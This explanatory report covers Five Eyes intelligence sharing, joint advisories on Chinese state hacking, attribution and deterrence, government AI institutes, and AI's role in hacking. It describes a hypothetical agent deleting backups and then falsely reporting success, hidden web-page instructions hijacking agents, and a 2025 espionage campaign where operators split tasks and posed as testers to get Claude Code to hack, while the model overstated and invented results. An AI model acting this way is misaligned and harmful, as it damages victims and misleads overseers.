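# Five Eyes cooperation on cyber threats and AI safety, and the limits of cooperation with China

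## What are the Five Eyes, and what do they share?

The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members mainly share signals intelligence, which is what their agencies learn by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The other four members read much of what the United States intercepts. The agencies that do the intercepting also help defend their own countries' networks, so the five governments use the alliance to share what they know about foreign state hackers, especially China's. Since 2023 their cyber agencies have also published joint advice on artificial intelligence. In 2026 the United States, which spies on the Chinese government, opened government talks with China on AI risk.

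### How two countries became five

The partnership grew out of wartime meetings at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre (BBC, *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*). On 5 March 1946, Britain and the United States signed the British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement (NSA, 2021). They later renamed it the UKUSA agreement, and it remains the basis of the alliance.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign. A November 1945 draft, released as NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), treated these self-governing Dominions as neither parties to the pact nor outsiders. The Americans could deal with Canada directly once they had heard London's views, but for Australia and New Zealand they had to go through London or get its approval.

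Official histories disagree about when Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined. NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010) gives 1948 for Canada and 1956 for the other two. Canada's signals agency, CSE, dates its own agreement to an exchange of letters in May and June 1949. The first letter, published as CSE's *CANUSA Agreement* (1949), mentions eighteen months of earlier informal talks, which may explain the 1948 date. *Intelligence partnerships* (2022), from Australia's agency, ASD, also gives 1956. The nickname "Five Eyes" came after the pact, and *Our history*, from New Zealand's agency, GCSB, traces it to the "EYES ONLY" marking, preceded by the five countries' initials, on reports that the partners shared.

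Few elected politicians knew much about the agreement. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, no Australian prime minister saw it until Gough Whitlam insisted on seeing it in 1973. The text did not become public until 2010.

### What the agreement commits them to

The fullest public version, released as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), is a revision that American and British officials had informally agreed by October 1956. Under it, each side by default gives the other everything its work on foreign communications produces: raw intercepts, analysis of who is talking to whom, broken codes and translations. An appendix adds that this should happen "continuously, currently, and without request".

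A party can keep a product out of the exchange only if it asks and the other party agrees. To withhold a method or technique, it only has to give notice, with a description full enough to convey what it is withholding. An agency can therefore withhold its code-breaking methods more easily than the contents of the messages it decodes.

The three later members got somewhat weaker terms. Britain and America promised not to pass each other's intercepts to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without the consent of the agency that produced them. The NSA and the Australian agency of the day, a joint British, Australian and New Zealand body in Melbourne, were to exchange material in full, but each could withhold some at its own discretion in special circumstances.

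It is hard to establish how much of this still holds because the current rules are secret. Privacy International, a campaign group, and a Yale law clinic sued for them in 2017, but the documents they obtained reveal only parts of the arrangement. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes an internal NSA review from 1985, which found that the original wording was so general that almost nothing in it had needed changing. In a 1993 memorandum, NSA staff complained that no single document set out what the United States and Britain exchanged. They proposed listing what the two countries did not share, because listing what they did would have taken too many staff hours. This is fair evidence that sharing with Britain was the norm.

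The sharing was never total, though. Kim and Perlin discuss a 1997 briefing for President Clinton that mentioned "U.S. ONLY" information as an exception. They also discuss an undated paper by an NSA liaison officer, which describes how a British official lobbied to place a British employee in a particular NSA post. The NSA refused because the post would have let Britain see operations that the Americans kept to themselves.

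The smaller members get more from the arrangement than they give. New Zealand's GCSB, for example, says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat to the country.

### The agencies

Each country has a signals intelligence agency, which works largely in secret, and a cyber agency, which talks to companies and the public. In June 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies and the NSA's cybersecurity director signed a joint warning about AI and hacking, the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026).

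| Country | Signals intelligence agency | Public-facing cyber agency |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| United Kingdom | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (Cyber Centre), part of CSE |
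| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), part of ASD |
| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCSB |

In the other four countries, the organisation that intercepts a hacker's traffic also runs the office that warns the victims. The United States splits this work between the NSA, which belongs to the Pentagon, and CISA, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the warning has to pass from one department to another. American joint notices often carry both agencies' names, sometimes with the FBI's as well.

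### Secret exchange, technical notices and public blame

People use "Five Eyes" to refer to several kinds of output that come from different offices and carry different weight. The agencies exchange classified material directly with each other under the UKUSA rules, and outsiders almost never see it.

A joint advisory is a public technical notice that several of the cyber agencies sign. It describes a threat and explains to people who run networks how to find and remove it. The allies have issued many about Chinese state hacking.

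Another category is the political statement, in which ministers or governments blame a state by name. These statements rest on what officials call attribution, a judgement about who carried out an operation. An agency can keep that judgement secret. Each of the five governments decides for itself whether to publish it, taking trade and diplomacy into account. The categories overlap a little, since an advisory may also name the state responsible. The June 2026 statement is also hard to classify. Cyber officials signed it, but they addressed it to company boards, and it lacks the technical detail a network engineer would need to spot an intruder.

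The shared label makes these outputs look more unified than they are. *Five eyes five countries* disputes the assumption that the intelligence relationship underlies everything the five countries do together. The NZ Herald, reporting on China's angry response to one joint statement, quoted a similar doubt about whether anything besides intelligence sharing holds the group together. That doubt seems to fit the founding documents, which commit agencies to exchange intercepts and do not cover foreign policy.

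### From intercept to public notice

To see how a secret becomes a warning, suppose an NSA team intercepts traffic between state hackers and a server they rent. The team learns the server's internet address and discovers that the server is controlling malicious software inside water companies in several countries.

The first report contains the address and an account of how the NSA got it. If the NSA does not share that kind of access with anyone, the analysts mark the report NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", and no partner may see it, including GCHQ. They can then write a second version without that account and mark it "REL TO USA, FVEY", which means that all five countries may read it. These releasability markings are separate from the secrecy level, so a top secret document can still go to all five countries. Both people and computers enforce them. Under a 2015 NSA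 directive that Kim and Perlin describe, a database open to a partner's staff must either contain only material marked for that partner or be able to hide the rest. A British analyst who searches for the address would find the second version and see no sign of the first.

GCHQ now has the address, but its use is restricted. Under a rule called originator control, GCHQ may not pass on shared intelligence without the consent of the agency that produced it. *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) includes a rare written example from a US-UK security agreement of 1961. The recipient government agrees not to release the information to a third government without approval, and not to use it "for other than the purpose given". So GCHQ must ask the NSA before telling France or a water company in Yorkshire.

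The NSA may well hesitate to share the address. Once defenders in five countries block it, the hackers will notice, move to another server, and perhaps work out how they were caught. The NSA would then lose its view of the group. But the water companies stay infected for as long as the NSA waits. The NSA could release the address alone, unclassified, without revealing its source. That is easier if a private security firm has found the same server on its own, because the hackers then have another explanation for their exposure.

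After that the address leaves the world of state secrets, and a different set of labels takes over. The Traffic Light Protocol is a convention for sensitive but unclassified warnings, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender picks the label:

- TLP:RED is for the named recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER lets a recipient share the warning on a need-to-know basis within its own organisation and with its clients. The stricter form, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, leaves out the clients.
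- TLP:GREEN allows sharing across a community, such as all water companies, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

CISA might send the address to infected companies at AMBER+STRICT, share it with the whole sector at GREEN a week later, and publish it at CLEAR in a joint advisory once the partners have checked their own networks and added what they found. Anyone who wants to share more widely than a label allows has to ask the sender, so the protocol works like a civilian version of originator control. It has no legal force of its own, and a company that leaks a RED warning mostly risks being left out of the next one.

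In the end, the public sees a server's address, some advice and the agencies' logos. Whether a minister publicly names the state behind the server is a separate decision.

Originator control can hinder oversight as well as slow warnings. Kim and colleagues point out that governments have read "third party" to include their own oversight bodies, so a watchdog examining a domestic agency may need a foreign agency's permission to see the file. They doubt that foreign partners would often give it. But they also grant that the rule can protect people, since it lets an agency stop its material from reaching a service that would misuse it. Their example of misuse is the case of Maher Arar. The United States received inaccurate Canadian intelligence about him, and American officials sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. Without some such rule, agencies would also share less, because any partner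 could pass their material on to its own partners.

### What the alliance is not

The Five Eyes is an intelligence pact, not a military alliance. The UKUSA text has an appendix on war, but it only organises the sharing of intercepts during a war in which the United States and Britain are already on the same side, and it doesn't oblige anyone to fight. The defence commitments among the five come from other treaties: NATO for the United States, Britain and Canada, and the ANZUS treaty of 1951 for Australia, New Zealand and the United States. A country can lose a defence commitment and stay in the intelligence pact, as New Zealand did when Washington suspended its ANZUS obligations to it in 1986 in a quarrel over nuclear ships.

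The Five Eyes also have no common budget. Each country pays for its own agencies, although one member sometimes pays another. Papers leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years.

The alliance cannot make law. Companies don't have to follow a joint advisory unless a national law or contract requires it, and the agencies that signed the June 2026 statement could only urge business leaders to act. Under the released NSA text, either side may end the founding agreement at any time by giving notice. The agreement has lasted eighty years, probably more because of habit and mutual usefulness than because of its written terms.

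### AI security, AI safety and the institutes that test models

The cyber agencies came to AI through security, which is only one of the concerns people have about it. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and preventing their use in attacks. For example, a thief might copy the files of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, or a criminal might use such a model to write malicious software. Both cases involve an adversary, and signals agencies have always dealt with adversaries.

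AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, including harm that no adversary intended. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools with little human approval, to clear space on a server. The agent deletes the only backups and then reports that all is well. The system acted against its developers' intentions without being attacked, so a better firewall would not have prevented the loss.

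The border between security and safety is blurry in places. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent which reads the page obeys them, and it is hard to separate the attack from the agent's own unreliability. The distinction still matters for diplomacy, because two rivals may both want AI agents that stay under control while each hopes that the other's networks stay easy to break into. The June 2026 statement falls on the security side, since it concerns hackers with better tools and the defences that companies need against them.

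The governments do most of their own testing of advanced AI models in separate government bodies, usually called AI institutes. Institute staff typically get access to a model through an agreement with the developer, sometimes before release. They give it tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, to find out what it can do. They also try to get around its safeguards, and they report their findings to the developer and to their own government. Britain's institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The American institute, also announced in 2023 with "Safety" in its name, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

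Neither institute is a spy agency, and neither can order a model off the market. They also fall outside the UKUSA agreement, which covers foreign communications. A test report on an American company's model is not a foreign communication, so the published text does not provide for sharing it automatically with the UK.

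## How do the allies answer a state hacking campaign together?

A joint response to state hackers usually begins when a victim or a security company notices an intruder. Officials in several countries then work out what happened, decide how sure they are about the culprit, and choose what to tell the public. Months or years later, the response may end in sanctions, criminal charges or the seizure of the hackers' servers. No treaty fixes the order of these steps. They often overlap, and an ally can take part in only some of them.

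| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone finds an intruder and reports it | The victim, a security company or an intelligence agency |
| Pooling evidence | Agencies compare what each has found | The agency that owns each piece of evidence |
| Confidence level | Analysts judge who did it and how sure they are | Each country's own analysts |
| Naming a state | A government makes the judgement public, or keeps it secret | Ministers in the four parliamentary countries; the White House and senior department officials in the United States |
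| Detection advice | Agencies publish a joint advisory | Each signing agency, for itself |
| Sanctions | A government freezes assets and bans dealings | The Treasury in the United States; the Foreign Office in Britain |
| Charges and disruption | Prosecutors indict hackers or take over their tools | In the United States, the Justice Department, with a grand jury or a judge |

### How officials settle who did it

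Private companies make many of the first discoveries because they run the networks and write the software that hackers abuse. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft exposed the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in May 2023 after seeing it steal data from infrastructure organisations in the US territory of Guam. Intelligence agencies are better placed to see the hackers' side of an operation, such as their servers or the officials who give them orders.

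Pooling evidence takes some negotiation because the agency that supplies a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it, a rule called originator control. Pooling helps when hackers have used the same server against victims in several countries, because investigators who had each seen an isolated break-in can then recognise a single campaign. But agreement among allies can be weaker evidence than it looks, since British, Canadian and Australian analysts may all have based the same view on the same NSA intercept.

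Analysts then have to say how sure they are. British intelligence uses a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90, and "almost certain" means 95 or more. American analysts use a similar scale, but also rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the evidence. An analyst can therefore judge it likely that a Chinese company ran a server but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on a single informant.

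When Britain sanctioned two Chinese companies on 9 December 2025, its announcement, *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity*, cited the NCSC's view that China's network of private cyber companies "almost certainly" supports state-linked operations. That judgement is about the industry as a whole and does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that either company took part in any particular break-in.

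In Britain the NCSC makes the technical judgement and ministers decide whether to publish it. These roles are less clearly separated in the United States, where the FBI, CISA and the NSA name China in technical advisories and prosecutors name it in court papers. Officials may also talk to a newspaper. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials were quite confident that China-linked hackers had broken into an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays the story. Neither country's scale for expressing confidence includes the term "quite confident", and the allies cannot sign on to a newspaper report.

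The allies then impose penalties. Sanctions freeze the target's assets in the country that imposes them and stop that country's firms from dealing with the target. Criminal charges rarely lead to a trial, since China does not extradite its own citizens, but they put evidence on record and make foreign travel risky for the accused. Prosecutors can also ask a judge to let them seize the hackers' web domains. In August 2026 the United States disrupted the platforms of a group called QTFY. *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes QTFY as a state-sponsored group that offers hacking services to the Chinese government and others.

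### Salt Typhoon: spying through the phone companies

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese espionage group that broke into telephone and internet companies. The public learned of the break-ins in autumn 2024. That November the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information American police had requested under court orders.

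Phone companies are a natural target for spies because their records show who calls whom, and often from where. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned around 2022 that weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation.

The United States acted before it had a wide coalition. In December 2024, US agencies and their counterparts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Britain, published advice for telecoms engineers. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan for its part in the campaign. CISA (2025) announced the full joint advisory on 27 August 2025. The advisory drew on investigations in several countries up to July of that year.

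Twenty-three agencies from thirteen countries, including the NSA, CISA and FBI, signed *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). It traces the hacking campaign back to at least 2021, lists telecommunications, government, transport, hotels and military infrastructure among the targets, and reports activity in all the Five Eyes countries and elsewhere. Stolen phone data, combined with data from hotels and transport firms, could let Chinese intelligence follow a person's communications and movements around the world.

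The agencies linked the operations to three companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. They said these firms supply products and services to China's intelligence services, including several units of the army and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency. They gave no probability for the link. They did not call the hackers "Salt Typhoon", because the activity they had seen only partly overlapped with what security companies track under that name.

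| Country | Agencies that signed the August 2025 advisory |
|---|---|
| United States | NSA; CISA; FBI; Department of Defense Cyber Crime Center |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security; Canadian Security Intelligence Service |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Czech Republic | National Cyber and Information Security Agency |
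| Finland | Security and Intelligence Service |
| Germany | Federal Intelligence Service; Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution; Federal Office for Information Security |
| Italy | External Intelligence and Security Agency; Internal Intelligence and Security Agency |
| Japan | National Cyber Office; National Police Agency |
| Netherlands | Defence Intelligence and Security Service; General Intelligence and Security Service |
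| Poland | Military Counterintelligence Service; Foreign Intelligence Agency |
| Spain | National Intelligence Centre |

SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reported that the hackers had targeted more than 200 American companies and were active across 80 countries. Some of those companies may have kept the hackers out. The agencies admitted that they often did not know how the hackers had first got in, and they asked victims to come forward with details. They also warned that their advice on removing the intruders might change as "ongoing coordinated operations dictate", so efforts to evict the hackers were evidently still going on when the advisory came out.

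The argument over who helped the hackers has continued. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, describes a congressional investigation into three Chinese state-owned carriers that had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. One carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. The Chinese experts in Chen (2026), in *US Congress 'Salt Typhoon' report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, responded to early press accounts of the investigation by saying that such claims misunderstand how global communications work. They have a point about the routes, because internet traffic crosses many carriers' networks on its way to a server, and a carrier need not know what it is carrying. The route is a reason to investigate the carrier further, but it does not show that the carrier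 took part in the hacking.

### Volt Typhoon: access kept for a crisis

The allies think the hacking group Volt Typhoon has been gaining hidden access to infrastructure so that China could disrupt it later, rather than to gather information. This is called pre-positioning.

The five countries published their first joint advisory on Volt Typhoon in May 2023, without other partners. According to Britain's NCSC, it described recent activity against US infrastructure and warned that the same techniques could work anywhere. A second advisory followed on 7 February 2024. CISA (2024) listed the US energy department, the environmental regulator and the transport security agency among its co-authors, which makes sense given the victims. The hackers had got into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, according to TSA (2024). *China-linked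 APT Volt Typhoon remained undetected for years in US infrastructure* (Paganini, 2024) reported that they had kept their access to some of those networks for at least five years.

The claim about pre-positioning is an inference from the choice of targets. A foreign spy service can learn a lot from a phone company but very little from a water company, so a group that stays quietly in a water company's network for years probably has another purpose. That reasoning is sensible, but intent is much harder to prove than access. The intruders had not shut anything down, and the same access could in principle be used for spying or sabotage.

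All five allies signed the warnings, but they did not all claim to face the same danger or to have reached the main conclusion themselves. A fact sheet for company leaders in March 2024 carried the logos of partner agencies, but CISA (2024) attributed the central judgement to "the U.S. authoring agencies" alone. Those agencies assessed that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks on American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict with the United States. In the February advisory, Canada's Cyber Centre had judged the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure to be lower than the threat to American infrastructure, though it expected damage in the United States to affect Canada too. Australia and New Zealand said only that their own infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

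The two campaigns also call for different responses. Every large state, including the five allies, spies on foreign communications, and governments tend to treat it as something to catch and stop. Preparing to cut off a city's water is closer to a military threat.

### Who signs, and who stays out

The coalition behind an advisory changes each time.

| Date | Subject | Countries signing |
|---|---|---|
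| May 2023 | Volt Typhoon | 5: the Five Eyes |
| February 2024 | Volt Typhoon | 5: the Five Eyes |
| December 2024 | Protecting telecoms networks after Salt Typhoon | 4: the Five Eyes without Britain |
| August 2025 | Salt Typhoon and related activity | 13: the Five Eyes and eight others |
| December 2025 | BRICKSTORM, a program for keeping hidden access | 2: the United States and Canada |
| April 2026 | Covert networks of hijacked devices | 10, including Germany, Japan and Sweden |
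| October 2026 | Integrity Technology Group and the hackers it helps | 7: the Five Eyes, Japan and Spain |

The number of signatories seems to depend on where the victims are and who has evidence, and it hasn't grown steadily. Volt Typhoon's known victims were in the United States and its territories, so signatures from the closest US partners were enough. Salt Typhoon reached dozens of countries, and many of their governments could contribute findings from their own investigations. Of the 23 signatures on the August 2025 advisory, fourteen came from outside the Five Eyes, including several from foreign intelligence services that seldom sign technical notices.

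A wide coalition makes it harder for China to dismiss an accusation as American, and it gets the advice to more defenders. Britain's NCSC stressed the number of countries involved when it linked the three companies to the campaign. Joint statements probably take longer, though, because every signatory has to clear the text.

An ally's missing signature is hard to interpret. On 4 December 2025 CISA, the NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre published their analysis of BRICKSTORM, which they tied to Chinese state hackers, without Britain, Australia or New Zealand. Those three may have doubted the finding, but they may equally have had no victims or been unable to clear the document in time. Britain was absent in December 2024 but signed the far more pointed advisory on Salt Typhoon eight months later, so its absence did not mean that it rejected the case against the group. France did not sign the August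 2025 advisory, although it leads an international initiative with Britain on the trade in hacking tools.

The allies differ more visibly over penalties. In March 2024 Britain blamed Chinese state-linked hackers for breaking into its Electoral Commission, and together with the United States it sanctioned a Chinese company and two men. That same week New Zealand accused China of hacking its parliament in 2021, but it imposed no sanctions because it had no law allowing them. Britain sanctioned Integrity Technology Group eleven months after the United States did. Its December 2025 sanctions also left out the three companies it had named over Salt Typhoon, though ministers cited that case in the announcement.

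The allies have kept issuing joint warnings even as relations with Beijing have improved. The Five Eyes countries issued a notice on Chinese spying in June 2026, a month after President Trump met Xi Jinping in China (Berger, *U.S., Five Eyes Issue Joint Notice on China Spying*, 2026).

The newest joint advisory on Chinese state-linked hacking, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), dates from 8 October 2026. In it, the FBI, CISA, NSA and seven partner agencies accused Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government links, of equipping hackers who steal data. The victims included American government bodies, manufacturers, hospitals, technology firms, police, schools and religious organisations. Others were in Southeast Asia, Africa and elsewhere in North America. The evidence came from FBI investigations, so the partners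 were mostly endorsing an American case. The next day, Arghire (2026), in *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools*, reported that the United States had seized two of the tools, MicroScan and FishHub, at almost the same time as the allies published their advice.

### China's denials and its charges against the NSA

China denies all of this. After the United States acted against QTFY in August 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the accusation lacked evidence and that China opposes hacking and fights it under its own law. In *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Feng (2026) also reports Lin's countercharge that the NSA had attacked China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time, and had prepared to disrupt it. Power grids, banks and phone networks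 all depend on accurate time, so Lin was in effect accusing the NSA of pre-positioning, as the Americans accuse Volt Typhoon of doing.

The Ministry of State Security had made the charge in October 2025. It said the NSA broke into the phones of the centre's staff from March 2022, used stolen passwords to enter its computers from 2023, and then deployed 42 hacking tools to try to reach the system that distributes precise time. China's national computer emergency team published a technical report to support the charge. Lin complained that the United States had never responded.

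The accusation describes a plausible kind of operation. The Snowden papers showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and a national time centre would be an obvious target for an intelligence service planning for war. But the details come from China, a party to the dispute, and nobody outside the country with independent access to the centre's computers appears to have confirmed them.

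Western claims have had a similar weakness, though to a lesser degree. American officials spent years calling Volt Typhoon highly sophisticated while giving few supporting details, as Zetter points out in *Silent Train* (2026). Still, private companies, including Microsoft and the network operator Lumen, have independently described parts of the group's activity from their own data. These firms are not neutral, because they do business with the US government, but they compete with one another, and rivals would gain by exposing a bad mistake.

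China's explanation of Volt Typhoon is less convincing than its account of the time centre. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the group was a criminal gang that extorts money, and that American agencies had invented the state connection to win larger budgets. Its evidence was that some technical traces in the allied advisory matched traces that companies had linked to the gang. This proves little, because hackers of all kinds share tools and rent the same servers. Extortionists also have to contact their victims to get paid, and Volt Typhoon stayed silent for years.

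Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials do not believe the denial themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as a tacit admission and a warning. But the remarks were indirect, and the story relies on people who described the meeting to the newspaper.

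### Does public blame change anything?

Governments give several reasons for publicly blaming a state for hacking. The usual ones, according to an article in The Conversation on the Electoral Commission hack, are that blame holds the culprit to account, shows that the victim is watching, and helps establish what states may do to each other. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis developed the last idea in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020). They argued that an accusation can help build a rule even if the accused never changes its behaviour, because other states' reactions reveal what they consider acceptable.

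*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of which one struck. The defender wants to punish the guilty attacker and no one else. If one state becomes more aggressive, it becomes the natural suspect for any attack. The others then draw less suspicion, so they attack more too. In this model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but some apparent improvements weaken it, including detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute and demanding too much certainty before retaliating. Identifying the attacker deters only because it guides the punishment, so a government that names a state and then does nothing has little reason, on this model, to expect the hacking to stop.

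In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets argued that more public attribution is not always better, since it carries risks that governments often understand poorly, and that officials should judge each case against a consistent goal. None of these three works measures whether Chinese hacking fell after an accusation. That would be very hard to measure, because outsiders can count only the intrusions that someone detects, and a government that has just announced a campaign is also looking harder for it.

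There is little sign that the named groups have been deterred. In early 2024 the United States took down a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its traffic. SecurityWeek later reported that the network had returned with the same core infrastructure and techniques. *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a related cluster, JDY, kept running after the takedown and now has more than 1,500 devices that search for targets, especially in US military networks.

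In October 2026 researchers described another hidden network, called Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon used it to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation. If so, the group was active for almost the whole time the allies were publicly accusing it.

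Still, running the new network, Silent Train, took more work than leaving the old one in place, because it consisted of hijacked devices that the hackers replaced quickly. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, argued in April 2026 that Chinese groups had deliberately moved to such networks to avoid accountability, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Cyber agencies share advice against covert networks*. If he is right, that is evidence that exposure hurts them. But the hackers would want to hide from ordinary network defenders even if no minister ever named China, so it's hard to say how much of the extra work public blame caused. Takedowns probably caused more of it, because the hackers then have to replace what was destroyed.

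Integrity Technology Group is a useful test of the allies' measures because it has faced nearly all of them. In 2024 a network that it managed infected more than 200,000 devices, according to the joint advisory of April 2026 distributed by the FBI's internet crime centre, IC3. The United States disrupted that network in September 2024 and sanctioned the company in January 2025, and Britain later sanctioned it too. Yet in October 2026 the allies still described the company, in the present tense, as a supplier to hackers. The measures appear to have failed, though the evidence is slightly weaker than it seems, because the FBI gathered it over several investigations and some of what it found may predate the sanctions. The company also has little to lose from American and British sanctions because its main customers are Chinese state bodies.

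In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi concluded that the United States lacks both adequate defences and a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking. They want it to impose tougher consequences for Chinese operations, alongside better information sharing and more secure networks. The 2015 US-China accord on commercial hacking came after indictments and a threat of sanctions, so it does not show that blame alone works.

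The case that advisories help defenders is stronger. The software flaws the allies listed in October 2026 had been public for years, the oldest since 2014, and the agencies investigating Salt Typhoon had found no use of previously unknown flaws. The hackers were getting in through flaws their victims could have fixed, so clear instructions about which to fix first should have prevented some break-ins. Nearly forty of the October advisory's 58 pages list technical traces for engineers to search for.

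However, lists of traces go out of date, and faster when hackers keep changing their devices. In their April 2026 advisory, the NCSC (2026) and 15 partner agencies from nine other countries therefore described a general method for defending against networks of hijacked devices. The method was meant to remain useful to engineers after the addresses changed, but it only helps companies that act on the advice.

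## How far has AI changed state hacking?

AI has made parts of state hacking much faster and cheaper. At least one Chinese state-sponsored group has let a model do most of the routine work of a spying campaign, and the best models of late 2026 can break into a well-secured test network without human help. It is harder to say how much more states are stealing as a result, because most measurements come from laboratory tests in which no defenders are trying to remove the hacker.

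People often conflate three skills when they discuss AI hacking. Finding a flaw means spotting a software mistake that an intruder could use. Exploiting it means working out how to use that mistake to take control of the machine. Running an operation means getting into an organisation's network, moving from one computer to another and taking something of value, ideally without being detected. Models have improved at all three, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

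### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed a group using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and describes it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

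The hackers' software split each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators pretended to work for security firms that were testing defences. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage, such as the move from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

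Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure measures effort and gives no extra weight to the most important decisions, which people still made. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

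Some outside researchers doubted the story. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get such cooperation from a model when other users kept getting refusals. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, thought the hackers had invented nothing new, and Anthropic wrote that they had relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools. More seriously, the company published no server addresses or other technical traces, so nobody else could check the account against their own records. It also did not explain how it had identified the group as Chinese. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

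The allies' joint advisories usually include such traces, so the evidence is thin by comparison. But Anthropic could see the requests to its own model, so it was well placed to judge how much of the work the model did. Its account of that is probably more reliable than its attribution, which outsiders have to take on trust.

Much of the labor that AI saves a spy service may be in the work after a break-in. In another sequence, the model spent two to six hours going through a victim's database and sorting what it took by intelligence value, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Groups like Salt Typhoon collect more data than analysts can easily read, so software that sorts it could be more useful to them than another way into a network.

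### Finding flaws: Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their own software first.

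The secrecy made the claims hard to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had left the role of human helpers unclear.

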